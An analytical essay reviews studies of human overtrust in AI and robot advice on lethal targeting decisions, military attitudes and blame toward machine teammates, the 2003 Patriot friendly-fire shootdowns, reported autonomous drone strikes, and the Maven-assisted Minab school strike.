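Participants in the identification experiments labelled targets but did not have to decide whether to attack them. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) added that decision and gave participants a robot adviser whose opinions were random.

### Reversing a decision to kill

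Each participant commanded a simulated armed drone that visited 12 sites. At each site, the screen flashed eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each, marked with a tick for enemies or a tilde for civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its mark, and the participant had to identify it from memory as "enemy" or "civilian". They rated their confidence from 0 to 100 and heard the robot's opinion. They could then change their answer before choosing to fire a missile or withdraw.

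Holbrook and colleagues ran the task with 135 students, who faced either a life-sized robot or a projection of it, and with 423 American adults online. The robot told participants that it could process the images but might be wrong. In fact, it did not process them, and it disagreed with participants at half the sites regardless of who was right. Participants did not learn during the mission whether any answer had been correct.

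| Measure | Students | Online adults |
|---|---|---|
| First answer correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed the label when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Kept the label when the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |
| Reversed the decision to fire or withdraw when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Final answer correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The online figures are slightly inconsistent. Holbrook and colleagues report that people changed wrong answers more readily than right ones, but if so, at least 45 per cent of the final answers should have been correct. Despite this inconsistency, the advice clearly reduced accuracy. Over a whole mission, accuracy fell by about half as much as it appears to in the table, because almost nobody changed an answer when the robot agreed with it.

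Participants reversed the decision to fire about as often as they reversed the label, so in this task the label largely determined whether they fired. If a commander leaves the firing decision to a person but takes the label from software, that person may therefore have very little control over the attack. Real commanders usually have other information, though, while these participants had only the label and the robot's assessment, which it repeated just before they chose.

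Participants changed their minds more readily if they had first said "enemy". Their odds of changing the label were about 1.6 times as high as for those who had first said "civilian", and their odds of reversing the decision about killing were more than twice as high. The researchers had warned participants that sparing enemies would also lead to civilian deaths, but many still seem to have treated mistaking a civilian for an enemy as worse than the reverse. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people may be less likely to follow bad advice to strike than bad advice to hold back.

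Participants' confidence also changed with the robot's opinion. Those who kept their answer became about 16 points more confident when the robot agreed and 8 or 9 points less confident when it disagreed. Those who switched to the robot's answer had started at about 50 points, compared with about 66 for those who kept their own despite its disagreement. Those who switched were no more confident afterwards, so they fired or withdrew on an answer they still doubted. The increase in confidence after agreement may be just as dangerous, because it makes people more certain of a wrong label, and counting reversals does not measure this effect.

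### Whether the participants trusted too much

Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust. The participants did trust the robot too much, since it was guessing, but they didn't know that. The online participants rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. When two judges with independent errors disagree on a yes-or-no question, the more accurate one is more likely to be right, so deferring to the robot made sense given these ratings.

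They also had little chance to discover their mistake. A student who is right 72 per cent of the time and a robot that is right 90 per cent of the time would disagree at about four sites in 12 on average, and by chance at six or more in roughly one mission in six. Disagreement at half the sites was therefore only a weak reason to suspect the robot. It is more troubling that people credited the robot with so much skill before it had shown any.

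The robot's appearance made little difference. The students deferred to the projection as readily as to the physical robot. Online, people changed their labels in 67.9 per cent of disagreements with a talking humanoid and in 65.1 per cent of disagreements with a plain machine that displayed its verdicts in a text box.

Holbrook and colleagues say the task does not resemble real military target identification. They designed it to make the stakes feel grave, by showing participants pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike. The task also tests memory for a mark, and when the photograph reappeared, it contained nothing participants could check their memory against. Over the strait, the nearest equivalent is a pilot who glimpses the deck once and then loses the video. A pilot who can replay the video is better able to reject bad advice.

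### Advice that people could check

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, Britain, China and Russia. Respondents looked at a partly hidden aircraft and used a short list of identifying features to decide whether it belonged to their own armed forces or to an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they classified ten aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds for each.

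In most rounds, respondents then received advice and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice came from a human analyst or an AI, whether it was right, and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing. In the remaining rounds, respondents received no advice.

Respondents changed 23 per cent of their answers after advice. Since the advice was right half the time, it must have contradicted about half of all answers, so people changed their answers in perhaps 45 per cent of disagreements. That rate is lower than in the drone task but still high. Respondents were most likely to follow a well-tested human, but they preferred the AI when the adviser was still in testing.

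The main finding is that respondents with some knowledge of AI were the most likely to change an answer after AI advice. Horowitz and Kahn combined quiz answers, familiarity and experience into an index of "AI background". With other factors held constant, the predicted chance of changing an answer was 20 per cent at the bottom of the index, rose to 25 per cent, and fell to 16 per cent at the top. Complete novices distrust AI, people with some knowledge rely on it too much, and the best informed know when to doubt it. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know.

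The evidence for the rise is stronger than for the fall. In the fitted model the curve turns down at about 0.42 on the index, but three-quarters of respondents scored below about 0.31. The 16 per cent figure seems to be the estimate for a perfect score of 1, which nobody achieved. At the highest actual score, 0.86, the same equation gives about 19 per cent, almost the same as for complete novices. The raw averages peak at a lower score, near the middle of the sample, but only 25 of some 9,000 people answered both quiz questions correctly.

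Some of the advice was right, so changing an answer is also not the same as automation bias. Horowitz and Kahn report that among people who had done badly in practice, the share of changes that were correct rose with knowledge of AI, from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent.

They defend the use of ordinary adults by arguing that fairly junior personnel identify aircraft and that there is no reason to expect them to behave differently from the public. However, the average respondent got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, close to the 2.5 expected from guessing. Someone performing at that level loses little accuracy by following a random adviser, whereas a trained operator has more reason to rely on their own judgment and will have to explain the result to a superior.

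### Cadets compared with the public

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, later gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, compared with 52 per cent for the civilians, which undermines the assumption that the public can stand in for military personnel.

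Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias in the easier rounds, in which respondents could check the aircraft against the guide. Civilians switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9.0 per cent of all easier rounds with AI advice, and cadets in 3.9 per cent. Among the rounds in which the AI was wrong, the adjusted figures were 18.2 and 8.3 per cent. The gap may be wider, because cadets probably started with more right answers and so had more chances to switch to a wrong one.

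Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, but whether the adviser was human made little difference. Neither factor affected the matched civilians. Giving more weight to well-tested advisers is the right kind of selectivity, although in this experiment those advisers were wrong as often as the others.

Kahn and colleagues also conclude that the two groups were equally prone to algorithm aversion, the rejection of good advice because it comes from a machine. They report rates of 44.4 per cent for cadets and 45.1 per cent for civilians, but these cannot be rates of rejecting good advice. The cadets' rate comes from 516 rounds, about as many as all the easier rounds with AI advice, so the AI was right in roughly 258 of them. If the cadets did as well as they had in practice, they would have disagreed with the AI in about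 60 of those 258 rounds, yet Kahn and colleagues count 229 cases of aversion. The count seems to include cadets who kept an answer that already matched the advice. The comparison therefore cannot show whether cadets reject good advice as often as civilians do.

The lower rate of automation bias is more convincing, but military education may not be the cause. The public survey dates from 2022 and the cadet survey from 2025, after chatbots had become common. The civilians came from nine countries, and 43 per cent were men, compared with 72 per cent of the cadets. Fewer than half of the cadets whom the course director invited completed the survey. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove that training caused the difference, and they recommend similar tests with non-commissioned officers and experienced officers, who are more likely to work in an operations room today.

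### What troops, officers and specialists say

People on the ground judge uncrewed aircraft from a different position because their lives may depend on them. In *Battlefield Responses to New Technologies*, Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider studied the US personnel who direct air strikes in support of ground troops. War on the Rocks quotes their finding that troops "see drones as riskier and less trustworthy than manned aircraft". They distinguished confidence, the belief that an uncrewed aircraft can complete a mission, from trust, the willingness to use one. They wrote that respondents wanted pilots with "skin in the game".

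This preference is about the pilot's exposure to danger more than the aircraft's autonomy, since the drones had human pilots who flew them from a safe distance. Respondents apparently thought that a pilot who shares the danger will try harder to protect them. Walzer's view that accepting risk proves a serious intention is similar, except that here the pilot proves it to friendly troops rather than to civilians. If the troops are right, sending the machine has a disadvantage that the expected-loss rule omits, but their belief alone does not show that remote crews perform worse.

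Critics replied in War on the Rocks that few of the troops may have known what they were judging. None of the people quoted in the original article described working with a drone, and the article did not say how many respondents had ever called one in for close air support. The critics added that drone crews are deeply engaged in such missions and care about no mission more.

Macdonald and Schneider replied in War on the Rocks, reporting that uncrewed aircraft had accounted for only 20 per cent of the average respondent's controls, the occasions on which the respondent directed an aircraft. Respondents with more than average experience of uncrewed aircraft preferred them slightly more, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.308). This result doesn't rule out the possibility that familiarity would change respondents' minds, as *Why Drones Are Still the Future of War* (2018),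 from the Washington think tank CNAS, predicted. The exchange also took place years before small drones became common over battlefields, so today's troops may answer differently.

Surveys about AI itself find both interest and caution. Kahn and colleagues summarise work by Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer, some of it with the philosopher Robert Sparrow. The military respondents trusted AI in theory but held a "conservative understanding of the appropriate use and oversight of AI". One of Lushenko's surveys was a conjoint experiment, in which respondents judge descriptions whose features vary at random. Unlike a single question about trust, this method can show which features of a system matter to officers. Lushenko also wrote "Trust But Verify", an essay in the Modern War Institute's *MWI Autonomy Papers 2* (2026).

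The West Point cadets also had mixed views. They were more likely than the matched civilians both to find AI exciting and to worry about its dangers. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is on balance more accurate than humans, by about 7 percentage points. Among the civilians, more agreed than disagreed, by about 27 points.

Objections are stronger when weapons are involved. In *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams*, McCarthy, Asiala and colleagues (2023) surveyed 12 people with military backgrounds and command experience, all employees of Sonalysts, the company carrying out the research. One wanted a human "in the loop" for any decision on weapons, navigation or other matters that could injure or kill. Another predicted that the law would never let an autonomous teammate replace a human in fire control, though this is not evidence of current law.

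Applied literally, the demand about navigation would stop the uncrewed aircraft from choosing its own route past a missile boat, even if a person made every identification. The demand does not distinguish between flying into danger and deciding what to attack.

Respondents strongly agreed that an agent should report its progress (an average of 4.67 out of 5) and accept guidance from teammates (4.50). They were divided on whether humans and agents should be able to swap roles. When asked what would make them trust an agent, they mentioned understanding its reasoning, a record of good performance, and having it signal when a problem was beyond its abilities.

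Twelve people from one company cannot represent the armed forces, and McCarthy and colleagues were collecting ideas for a research simulator, not measuring opinion. The respondents also had little or no experience with autonomous agents. Five said they used no autonomous systems, and others named things like car navigation and computer games. Their objections are worth considering as arguments, but they are not evidence of how people feel after months of working with a capable agent.

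A more recent field study, *Robots in the moral loop*, compared advice from a robot with advice from a human in ethical military decisions. Participants often doubted the robot's moral authority even when they agreed with its suggestion. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Some said they would use the robot for information but not for advice, and nobody reported following it blindly. These are self-reports, however, and people influenced by a robot may not know it or may not want to admit it.

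### Blame for a machine teammate

The philosophical dispute over the responsibility gap concerns who deserves blame, while psychologists study whom people actually blame. Blame can affect behaviour even when it is unfair. Gall and Stanton (2024), in *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming*, tested whether an agent's rank and appearance affect whom people blame.

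Of the 32 people recruited through Facebook, 31 finished the experiment and were included in the analysis. Players in a simple air-traffic game guided aircraft to a runway past a zone of enemy fire. An agent recommended routes, which players could accept, reject or ignore. Each player completed 24 missions of up to 40 seconds with six agents, each shown with a human-like or machine-like picture and one, two or three stars. The player always had two stars. All the agents had the same error rates. After each mission, the player rated how far the agent was responsible for errors and problems on a scale of 1 to 7.

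| Agent's rank | Average blame, human-like | Average blame, machine-like |
|---|---|---|
| One star, below the player | 2.93 | 3.22 |
| Two stars, equal to the player | 3.25 | 3.01 |
| Three stars, above the player | 3.55 | 3.19 |

Players blamed the senior human-like agent more than the junior one, by 0.62 points overall and 0.92 in the hard missions. Rank had no such effect for the machine-like agents. Gall and Stanton argue that a human-like appearance leads people to apply social rules, including the rule that a boss is responsible for more than a subordinate. Some players said they had expected more from an agent with three stars.

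The result is fragile. When Gall and Stanton asked players whether each agent had seemed a leader or a follower, the answers did not differ significantly by rank (p = 0.921). The human-like agents also differed in hair and eye colour, so players may have reacted to those differences instead of to rank. Gall and Stanton conclude that people accept more blame when the agent is junior and human-like, but both questions were only about the agent's blame, and players who blamed the agent less may have blamed bad luck instead of themselves.

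Players were more likely to accept advice from junior agents than from senior ones, with odds about 1.6 times as high, and more likely to accept it from human-like agents than from machine-like ones. The researchers had expected a different pattern. Players accepted only about a fifth of all recommendations, but the study counted ignored advice as distrust, and a player with eight aircraft on the screen may have run out of time to respond. Whether the aircraft carried passengers or supplies had no clear overall effect on acceptance, but the passengers were imaginary, so this is weak evidence of how people would act with a real crew at risk.

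Gall and Stanton also describe an experiment by Malle, Magar and Scheutz (2019) that is closer to the use of force. People read about a drone pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI that had to choose between launching a strike that endangered a child and cancelling it at the risk of a terrorist attack. They blamed the human pilot far more for cancelling than for launching, but blamed the artificial agents to a similar degree for either choice. One explanation is that people see the pilot, but not the machine, as part of a chain of command. Many were also uneasy about judging a machine morally, with 72 per cent comfortable judging the AI and only 51 per cent comfortable judging the drone.

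Studies of blame for road accidents have produced conflicting results. Gall and Stanton cite one study in which people held an autonomous car less responsible than a human driver for an equally severe crash, and another in which they judged the automation and its designers more harshly. In the first study, people placed much of the blame on the manufacturer and the government. An operator who hands a task to a machine therefore cannot be sure who will be blamed if it goes wrong.

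### How blame could change what people delegate

Suppose that the pilot over the strait cares only about avoiding blame. In the earlier worked example, the pilot mislabels 2 vessels in 100 and the machine 5 in 100. If the pilot takes full blame for personal mistakes and a share *s* for the machine's, delegation reduces the pilot's expected blame when

0.05 × *s* < 0.02, or *s* < 0.4

A pilot who expects to take a quarter of the blame for the machine's mistakes will therefore let it label the vessels, even though the fishing crews are then mislabeled two and a half times as often. If people would blame the pilot more for trusting a machine than for an honest mistake, the pilot would leave the machine off even when it was somewhat more accurate than the pilot. At *s* = 1.5, the pilot would use the machine only if it mislabeled fewer than 1.3 vessels in 100.

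Blame can also distort how a pilot reviews a label. A pilot can be blamed for following a wrong label or for overruling a right one. If overruling a right label brings three times as much blame as following a wrong one, a pilot who wants to avoid blame should overrule only when the label is more than 75 per cent likely to be wrong. Malle and colleagues found that people blamed a pilot more for holding back than for attacking, which suggests that such an imbalance is possible. A pilot who doubts a "hostile" label may then say nothing to avoid blame.

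None of these experiments tested this reasoning directly, and Gall and Stanton's results do not support a simple version of it. If people delegated to escape blame, they should have accepted more advice from the senior human-like agent, which they were readiest to blame, but they accepted more from its junior counterpart. However, the players were not going to be judged by a superior, a court or the press, so they had no blame to escape. A better test would be to tell operators in advance how an outside panel would divide the blame, vary that division, and see whether they delegated more as their own share fell.

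### Where words and choices conflict

As a group, the cadets' choices matched their stated views: they doubted the accuracy of AI more than civilians did, and they followed wrong advice less often. But in Kahn and colleagues' regression, which covered both groups, a person's general attitude to AI did not predict whether that person would follow a wrong recommendation. Horowitz and Kahn do report that people who trusted AI more relied on it more, but their regression table gives attitudes a negative coefficient, which would mean the opposite unless the scale runs in reverse. A commander who wants to know which operators will catch a wrong label should test them on labels rather than give them a questionnaire.

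The findings conflict most over the decision to fire. McCarthy's respondents wanted a human involved in the decision, and participants in *Robots in the moral loop* said they would not surrender their moral judgment to a machine. Holbrook's participants made every decision themselves, yet they reversed most of those that the robot disputed. They still held to the moral principle of killing enemies and sparing civilians, but the robot changed their minds about who was an enemy and who was a civilian. Someone can therefore sincerely refuse moral advice from a machine and still kill the wrong people because the machine mislabeled them.

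The specialists and the students did different things, so nobody has shown that the specialists would defer as the students did. The cadets' results suggest that people with military training might defer less, at least when they can check the evidence. Researchers could test this by asking officers what authority they would give an agent and then having the same officers review its labels, some of which would be wrong.

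The controllers preferred crewed aircraft, whereas players in the Georgia Tech game readily sent the agent into weapon range. This may be because the players were protecting their own aircraft, while the troops were asking for protection. People may be glad to let a machine face danger in their place and still want a human overhead when they are under fire. On a joint mission, the pilot over the strait could reasonably want to send the uncrewed aircraft, while the crew of a friendly ship below wanted the pilot to come closer.

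## Accident investigations and reports from combat

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army air defence crews twice shot down a friendly aircraft they had mistaken for a missile, killing three airmen in total. As in the identification experiments, a machine labelled the targets and a person could object, but these operators also believed that they or nearby troops were under attack.

### How Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft

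The Patriot is an air and missile defence system. Its radar tracks objects, its computer classifies them, and its launchers fire interceptors. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a system built to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley, an Army Research Laboratory psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of such systems, thinks this mode suited Safeguard but not Patriot, which covers lower, more crowded airspace.

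*Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (UK Ministry of Defence, 2004) summarises the Royal Air Force inquiry into how a Patriot crew came to fire on a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. The crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when its display showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters, coming straight at it. The crew challenged the object through IFF ("identification friend or foe"), in which friendly aircraft automatically answer a coded signal, and fired when it received no answer.

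The computer applied the label because its criteria were loose enough to cover the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and a Tornado starting its descent met them. The inquiry board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. In signal detection terms, the crew had to work with a low threshold for "missile" that somebody else had set.

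Other safeguards failed. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably in its power supply, and the crew got no warning of it. The Patriot battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used, although a power failure might have disabled that too. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery and lacked the wider picture of the airspace that might have shown the Tornado to be friendly.

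The British board said the crew had about a minute, but *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than 10 seconds. The two figures may measure different things, such as the whole approach and the last moment for a decision. The difference matters because a minute might be long enough to query the neighbouring battery by radio, while in ten seconds a crew can do little except follow its training.

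The board also concluded that if the crew had held fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its course changed. But the crew members thought they were the target, so waiting seemed likely to get them killed. Operators controlling the radar from a safe distance could have waited those extra seconds without risking their lives, just as a remote judge over the strait can ask for a second pass.

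Patriot crews had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had practised recognising generic threats but not spotting false alarms. US Central Command found no negligence. American Forces Press Service reported in *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) that nobody had faced charges or discipline. Hawley blames automation bias, among other things, but the term fits only loosely because the crew's own display showed nothing that contradicted the label.

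After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted another check before any launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. On 2 April the system falsely detected a ballistic missile, apparently because of electromagnetic interference. In Hawley's account, the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for a missile, found none, and hit a Navy F/A-18 in the area.

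In the official version, people decided to fire, whereas in Hawley's a person set off an attack by accident. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes a Central Command summary in which two batteries and a command centre all mistook the aircraft itself for a missile. Their matching reports made them more confident, and the centre ordered two launches. The summary did not explain how operators had confused an aircraft with a much faster missile.

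The agreement between the stations may have been very weak evidence. If the same interference affected both radars, or if one station's report shaped how the others read their screens, the stations were repeating one mistake. Two frames from one camera over the strait have the same problem, but people find agreement between colleagues more convincing.

Hawley reports that an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, who had failed to stop the engagement after the launch. Hawley thought the recommendation was unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Central Command eventually said that no disciplinary action was warranted.

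### Earlier causes and later changes

Others had chances to prevent these deaths before the crews did. According to Hawley, operational tests before the war had shown that Patriot's software misclassified targets, but developers did not fully fix the problem, and operator training did not include a warning about it. The Army board criticised "rote drills" that left little room for judgment, and it considered the system too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard". Inexperienced soldiers also tended to hold key positions.

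Hawley had warned about much of this in an unpublished 1992 paper, so he has an interest in being proved right. But the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Secretary of Defense, reached similar conclusions. It found that operation was largely automatic, that air defence systems were poorly linked, and that the IFF system performed poorly, as many exercises had already shown.

*Machine Failing* (2024) looks for the cause in how armed forces buy systems and develop software. Its four cases are the Patriot shootdowns, the *McCain* collision, the USS *Vincennes*'s destruction of an Iranian airliner in 1988, and software upgrades during the Kabul airlift of 2021. This explanation is compatible with that of Hawley, who complains that the Pentagon fixes its requirements at the start and then moves in one direction through development, testing and use, which makes it hard to act on what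 users discover. If either explanation is right, retraining a crew would leave much of the problem unsolved.

The quickest change came after the F/A-18 was shot down, when the Air Force stopped Patriot units from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. This protected friendly aircraft but, in Hawley's view, took Patriot out of the fight, because a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can give permission. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles, so the restriction was never tested against one. Similar limits were still in force in 2017.

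The Army also accepted that the system could be wrong. It added oversight of engagement decisions, trained operators on situations like those of 2003 and taught them how to question a classification. But it did not substantially lengthen the training, and operators still moved on before they became truly proficient. In a 2006 test of new software, Hawley and his colleagues saw simulated attacks on friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, far too often. The Defense Science Board recommended more operator control but recognised that heavy missile attacks need a largely automatic defence, and Hawley agrees that a large salvo would overwhelm people.

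### Two mistakes out of how many

US Patriot units fired on 11 occasions in the campaign, nine times at ballistic missiles and twice, by mistake, at friendly aircraft. Hawley therefore gives an error rate of 18 per cent. The Defense Science Board counts about 41,000 coalition flights, so the same two errors amount to one shootdown in 20,500 flights.

The 18 per cent figure helps an operator decide whether to trust the system when it recommends firing, while a pilot flying home past a battery would care more about the other figure. Neither figure is precise. Two errors in 11 are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 2 to 52 per cent, and many of the 41,000 flights must have stayed well away from any Patriot, so the risk to the others was higher. The Defense Science Board estimates that the batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. With so many friendly aircraft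 in the sky and only nine enemy missiles, even a very reliable classifier could be expected to cause some friendly deaths.

Neither figure includes near misses. FlightGlobal reports that on 25 March, between the two shootdowns, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot radar after the system had targeted it. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of close calls in the 1991 Gulf War. A near miss is recorded only if somebody notices and reports it. The most detailed records are often not public. The Defense Science Board published a short summary but classified its full report, and the Army board's findings are also classified.

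The same kind of mistake happened again in December 2024, when the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a missile from the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen, and shot it down over the Red Sea. Both aviators ejected safely, according to New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI*. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the crew of a second jet watched another of the ship's missiles fall into the sea. The strike group had been in the Red Sea for seven days and had just faced a volley of drones and anti-ship missiles, which came earlier than the *Gettysburg*'s crew had expected.

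### Machines sent ahead of people

Air defence systems classify targets while their crews stay in danger. Armies are now trying the opposite, sending machines forward while people judge targets from further back. The US Army wants robots instead of soldiers to make first contact with an enemy. This goal is not yet evidence of how well such units would fight or identify what they meet.

*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, gives an example of how losing a crewed aircraft can put more people at risk. The United States lost an F-15E fighter over Iran on 2 April 2026, and the operation to rescue its two crew members involved 155 aircraft and hundreds of personnel. A lost drone would not prompt a rescue on that scale. The expected-loss rule in the worked example counted only the pilot. If 200 rescuers each faced a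 one-in-a-thousand chance of death, the rescue would add 0.2 expected deaths, or 200 points on top of the 1,000 for the pilot.

Ukraine has by far the most experience of sending machines into combat. CSIS estimates that drones carry out roughly 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides of the war there, and that Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month, of about 400 types. Reconnaissance drones work in groups with drones that drop bombs or crash into their targets. Aerial, ground and maritime robots carry supplies, evacuate the wounded, and lay and clear mines. The exact percentages are hard to check, but the shift towards machines is well established.

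Most of these machines do not judge targets by themselves. CSIS describes a typical strike with one small drone as the work of three to six people, including a pilot, someone who watches the sensor feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander who decides whether to attack. This resembles the remote human judge, which had the lowest expected loss in the worked example. Drone use in Ukraine shows that armies can operate this way on a huge scale, but not how often people were right about the target or how many soldiers would have died without the drones. Some missions would never have taken place if a person had had to go, so an analyst cannot count each lost drone as a life saved.

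Most drones crash or drift off course if jamming, terrain or distance breaks their radio link. Developers can respond with navigation aids and automatic target recognition, which CSIS calls routine in Ukraine. Both help a drone complete an attack that a person has chosen. The risk of losing the link could also lead an army to let the drone choose the target, but the evidence for this is much weaker.

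### Reports of attacks without a link

CSIS states that, despite the marketing, no one has fielded a drone with true end-to-end autonomy on board, meaning one that can take a goal, plan its route, navigate without GPS, find and identify a target, and choose how to strike it. It says Russia has come closest with the V2U drone. Yet in the same paper, CSIS calls the V2U "fully autonomous" and later says Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems.

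The statements are compatible only if "fully autonomous" means something less than "end-to-end". A drone that flies a route set by people and then picks a vehicle to hit would fall short of CSIS's standard but still meet the US definition of an autonomous weapon system. The first statement is therefore not proof that no autonomous weapons are in use.

Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* describes two incidents from the summer of 2026 that may have involved such weapons. According to a report published on 10 June, Ukrainian forces had used ten "Terminator" drones with no human in the loop. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, said the drones had lost their communications link and relied on onboard AI to identify and attack targets, reportedly killing Russian soldiers.

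This claim comes from a developer, and developers sell this kind of product and have little reason to publicise failed trials. It may be true, since the individual functions exist, but it omits the details that matter most for identification, including whether people had chosen the area, what the software could recognise, and whether any drone attacked the wrong thing or found nothing. Drones sent where only enemy soldiers are likely to be can have a high success rate without being able to tell a soldier from a farmer.

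In July a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, in southern Ukraine. The wreckage contained cameras and an Nvidia chip, but apparently no antenna for communicating with an operator. Ukrainian air defence commanders concluded that the drone had guided itself entirely.

This is the stronger report because physical evidence supports it. If the drone really had no antenna, nobody could have steered it or called it off in flight, but that does not show that it selected its victims. Someone could have entered a fixed destination before launch, and the drone could have used its cameras and chip to navigate there by the landscape, much as a cruise missile does. The commanders may know more than the press has reported, such as what software was on the chip. The deaths do not show whether the drone chose its target either, because it may have mistaken civilians for something else, missed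 its target, or hit exactly what its operators intended.

Together, the two incidents make it plausible that armies have begun to let some drones finish an attack without a person, though neither refutes CSIS's judgment about end-to-end autonomy. No one outside the forces involved knows how often drones do this or what their error rate is.

### Target selection at speed in the war with Iran

When the United States went to war with Iran in February 2026, its targeting staff used Palantir's Maven Smart System, software that combines satellite images, surveillance and other intelligence in one display. According to NDTV, machine-learning models identify objects and give potential targets confidence scores, and the system then suggests weapons and ranks courses of action. A person gives the final approval. An article in War on the Rocks adds that Maven ran Claude, a language model from Anthropic,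 which helped generate and prioritise targets.

Maven is used in several steps of the kill chain, but it does not enter danger or fire weapons. Whether people still judge the targets themselves depends on how much they check its output.

Central Command reported more than 1,000 targets struck in the first 24 hours and, according to NDTV, over 13,000 by April. The War on the Rocks article divides the day by the first figure and gets about 86 seconds for each decision. But this is the average interval between strikes, not the time anyone spent on a target. If 50 teams had worked in parallel, each could have spent about 72 minutes on each target. Staff may also have reviewed many of the first day's targets before the war began. To measure review time, an investigator would need logs showing when someone opened and approved each file.

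The evidence that reviewers were rushed is stronger. To explain the strike on a school in the southern city of Minab, officials familiar with an internal Pentagon investigation told Bloomberg that the order for an overwhelming opening assault had left less time to finalise targets.

### The Minab school strike

On 28 February, the first day of the war, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school. The Pentagon investigation reportedly put the number of children killed at 123, while a UN fact-finding mission counted more than 150 dead in all. The Pentagon has not released its investigation, and public knowledge of it comes mainly from officials who spoke to Bloomberg in September. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* and The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* are among the reports that repeat the officials'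 account, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* reports that the targeting database had mislabelled the school for years. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, and the database still listed the site as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. By 2017, satellite images showed walls and entrances that separated the school from the compound. Images from 2018 showed painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. In 2019 an American analyst noticed changes and recorded them, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database. Later reviews of the building did not correct the database either.

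So an analyst had made at least part of the right identification without anyone entering danger. Commercial satellites had photographed the playground. Sending a machine in place of a pilot would not have solved the problem, because the force already had a view of the site but lacked a way to get what the analyst had seen to the people who chose targets.

The officials also blamed cuts in the staff who work on protecting civilians, a shortage of time, and excessive reliance on Maven by some Central Command personnel, who reportedly expected the software to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The company has since built tools to recheck intelligence and look for reasons to disqualify a target.

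Both sides could be right, because software can work as designed while its users rely on it for a check it never performed. The staff seem to have treated the absence of a warning as a sign that the data were sound. This resembles the veto mode in the drone experiment, where nothing prompted anyone to look. Lee and See's idea of functional specificity also applies, since trusting Maven to gather information is no reason to trust it to detect when that information is out of date.

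A tool that speeds up targeting can increase the number of mistakes even if it makes none itself. Suppose, for illustration, that 65 of 13,000 targets are wrong because their labels are outdated. Reviewers who catch 80 per cent of these would let 13 through, but if haste means they catch only 40 per cent, they would let 39 through. Investigators could then find no fault in the software.

It remains unknown whether Maven proposed the school as a target, ranked it, or only displayed a site that planners had already chosen. The New Indian Express notes that the available reporting does not establish that an AI system independently decided to attack the school, and the Zee News article reports no evidence that Maven malfunctioned. It is also not public what the screen showed the person who approved the strike, or whether that person looked at a recent image. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central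 Command, has said that humans keep the final decision on what to attack. Even if they do, the approver may still depend on a false label. In September, witnesses told Congress that human approval might not be enough, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks at Minab and Lamerd. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* reports that the United States denies the claims. The mission's finding concerns responsibility for the attacks and does not establish what the software did.

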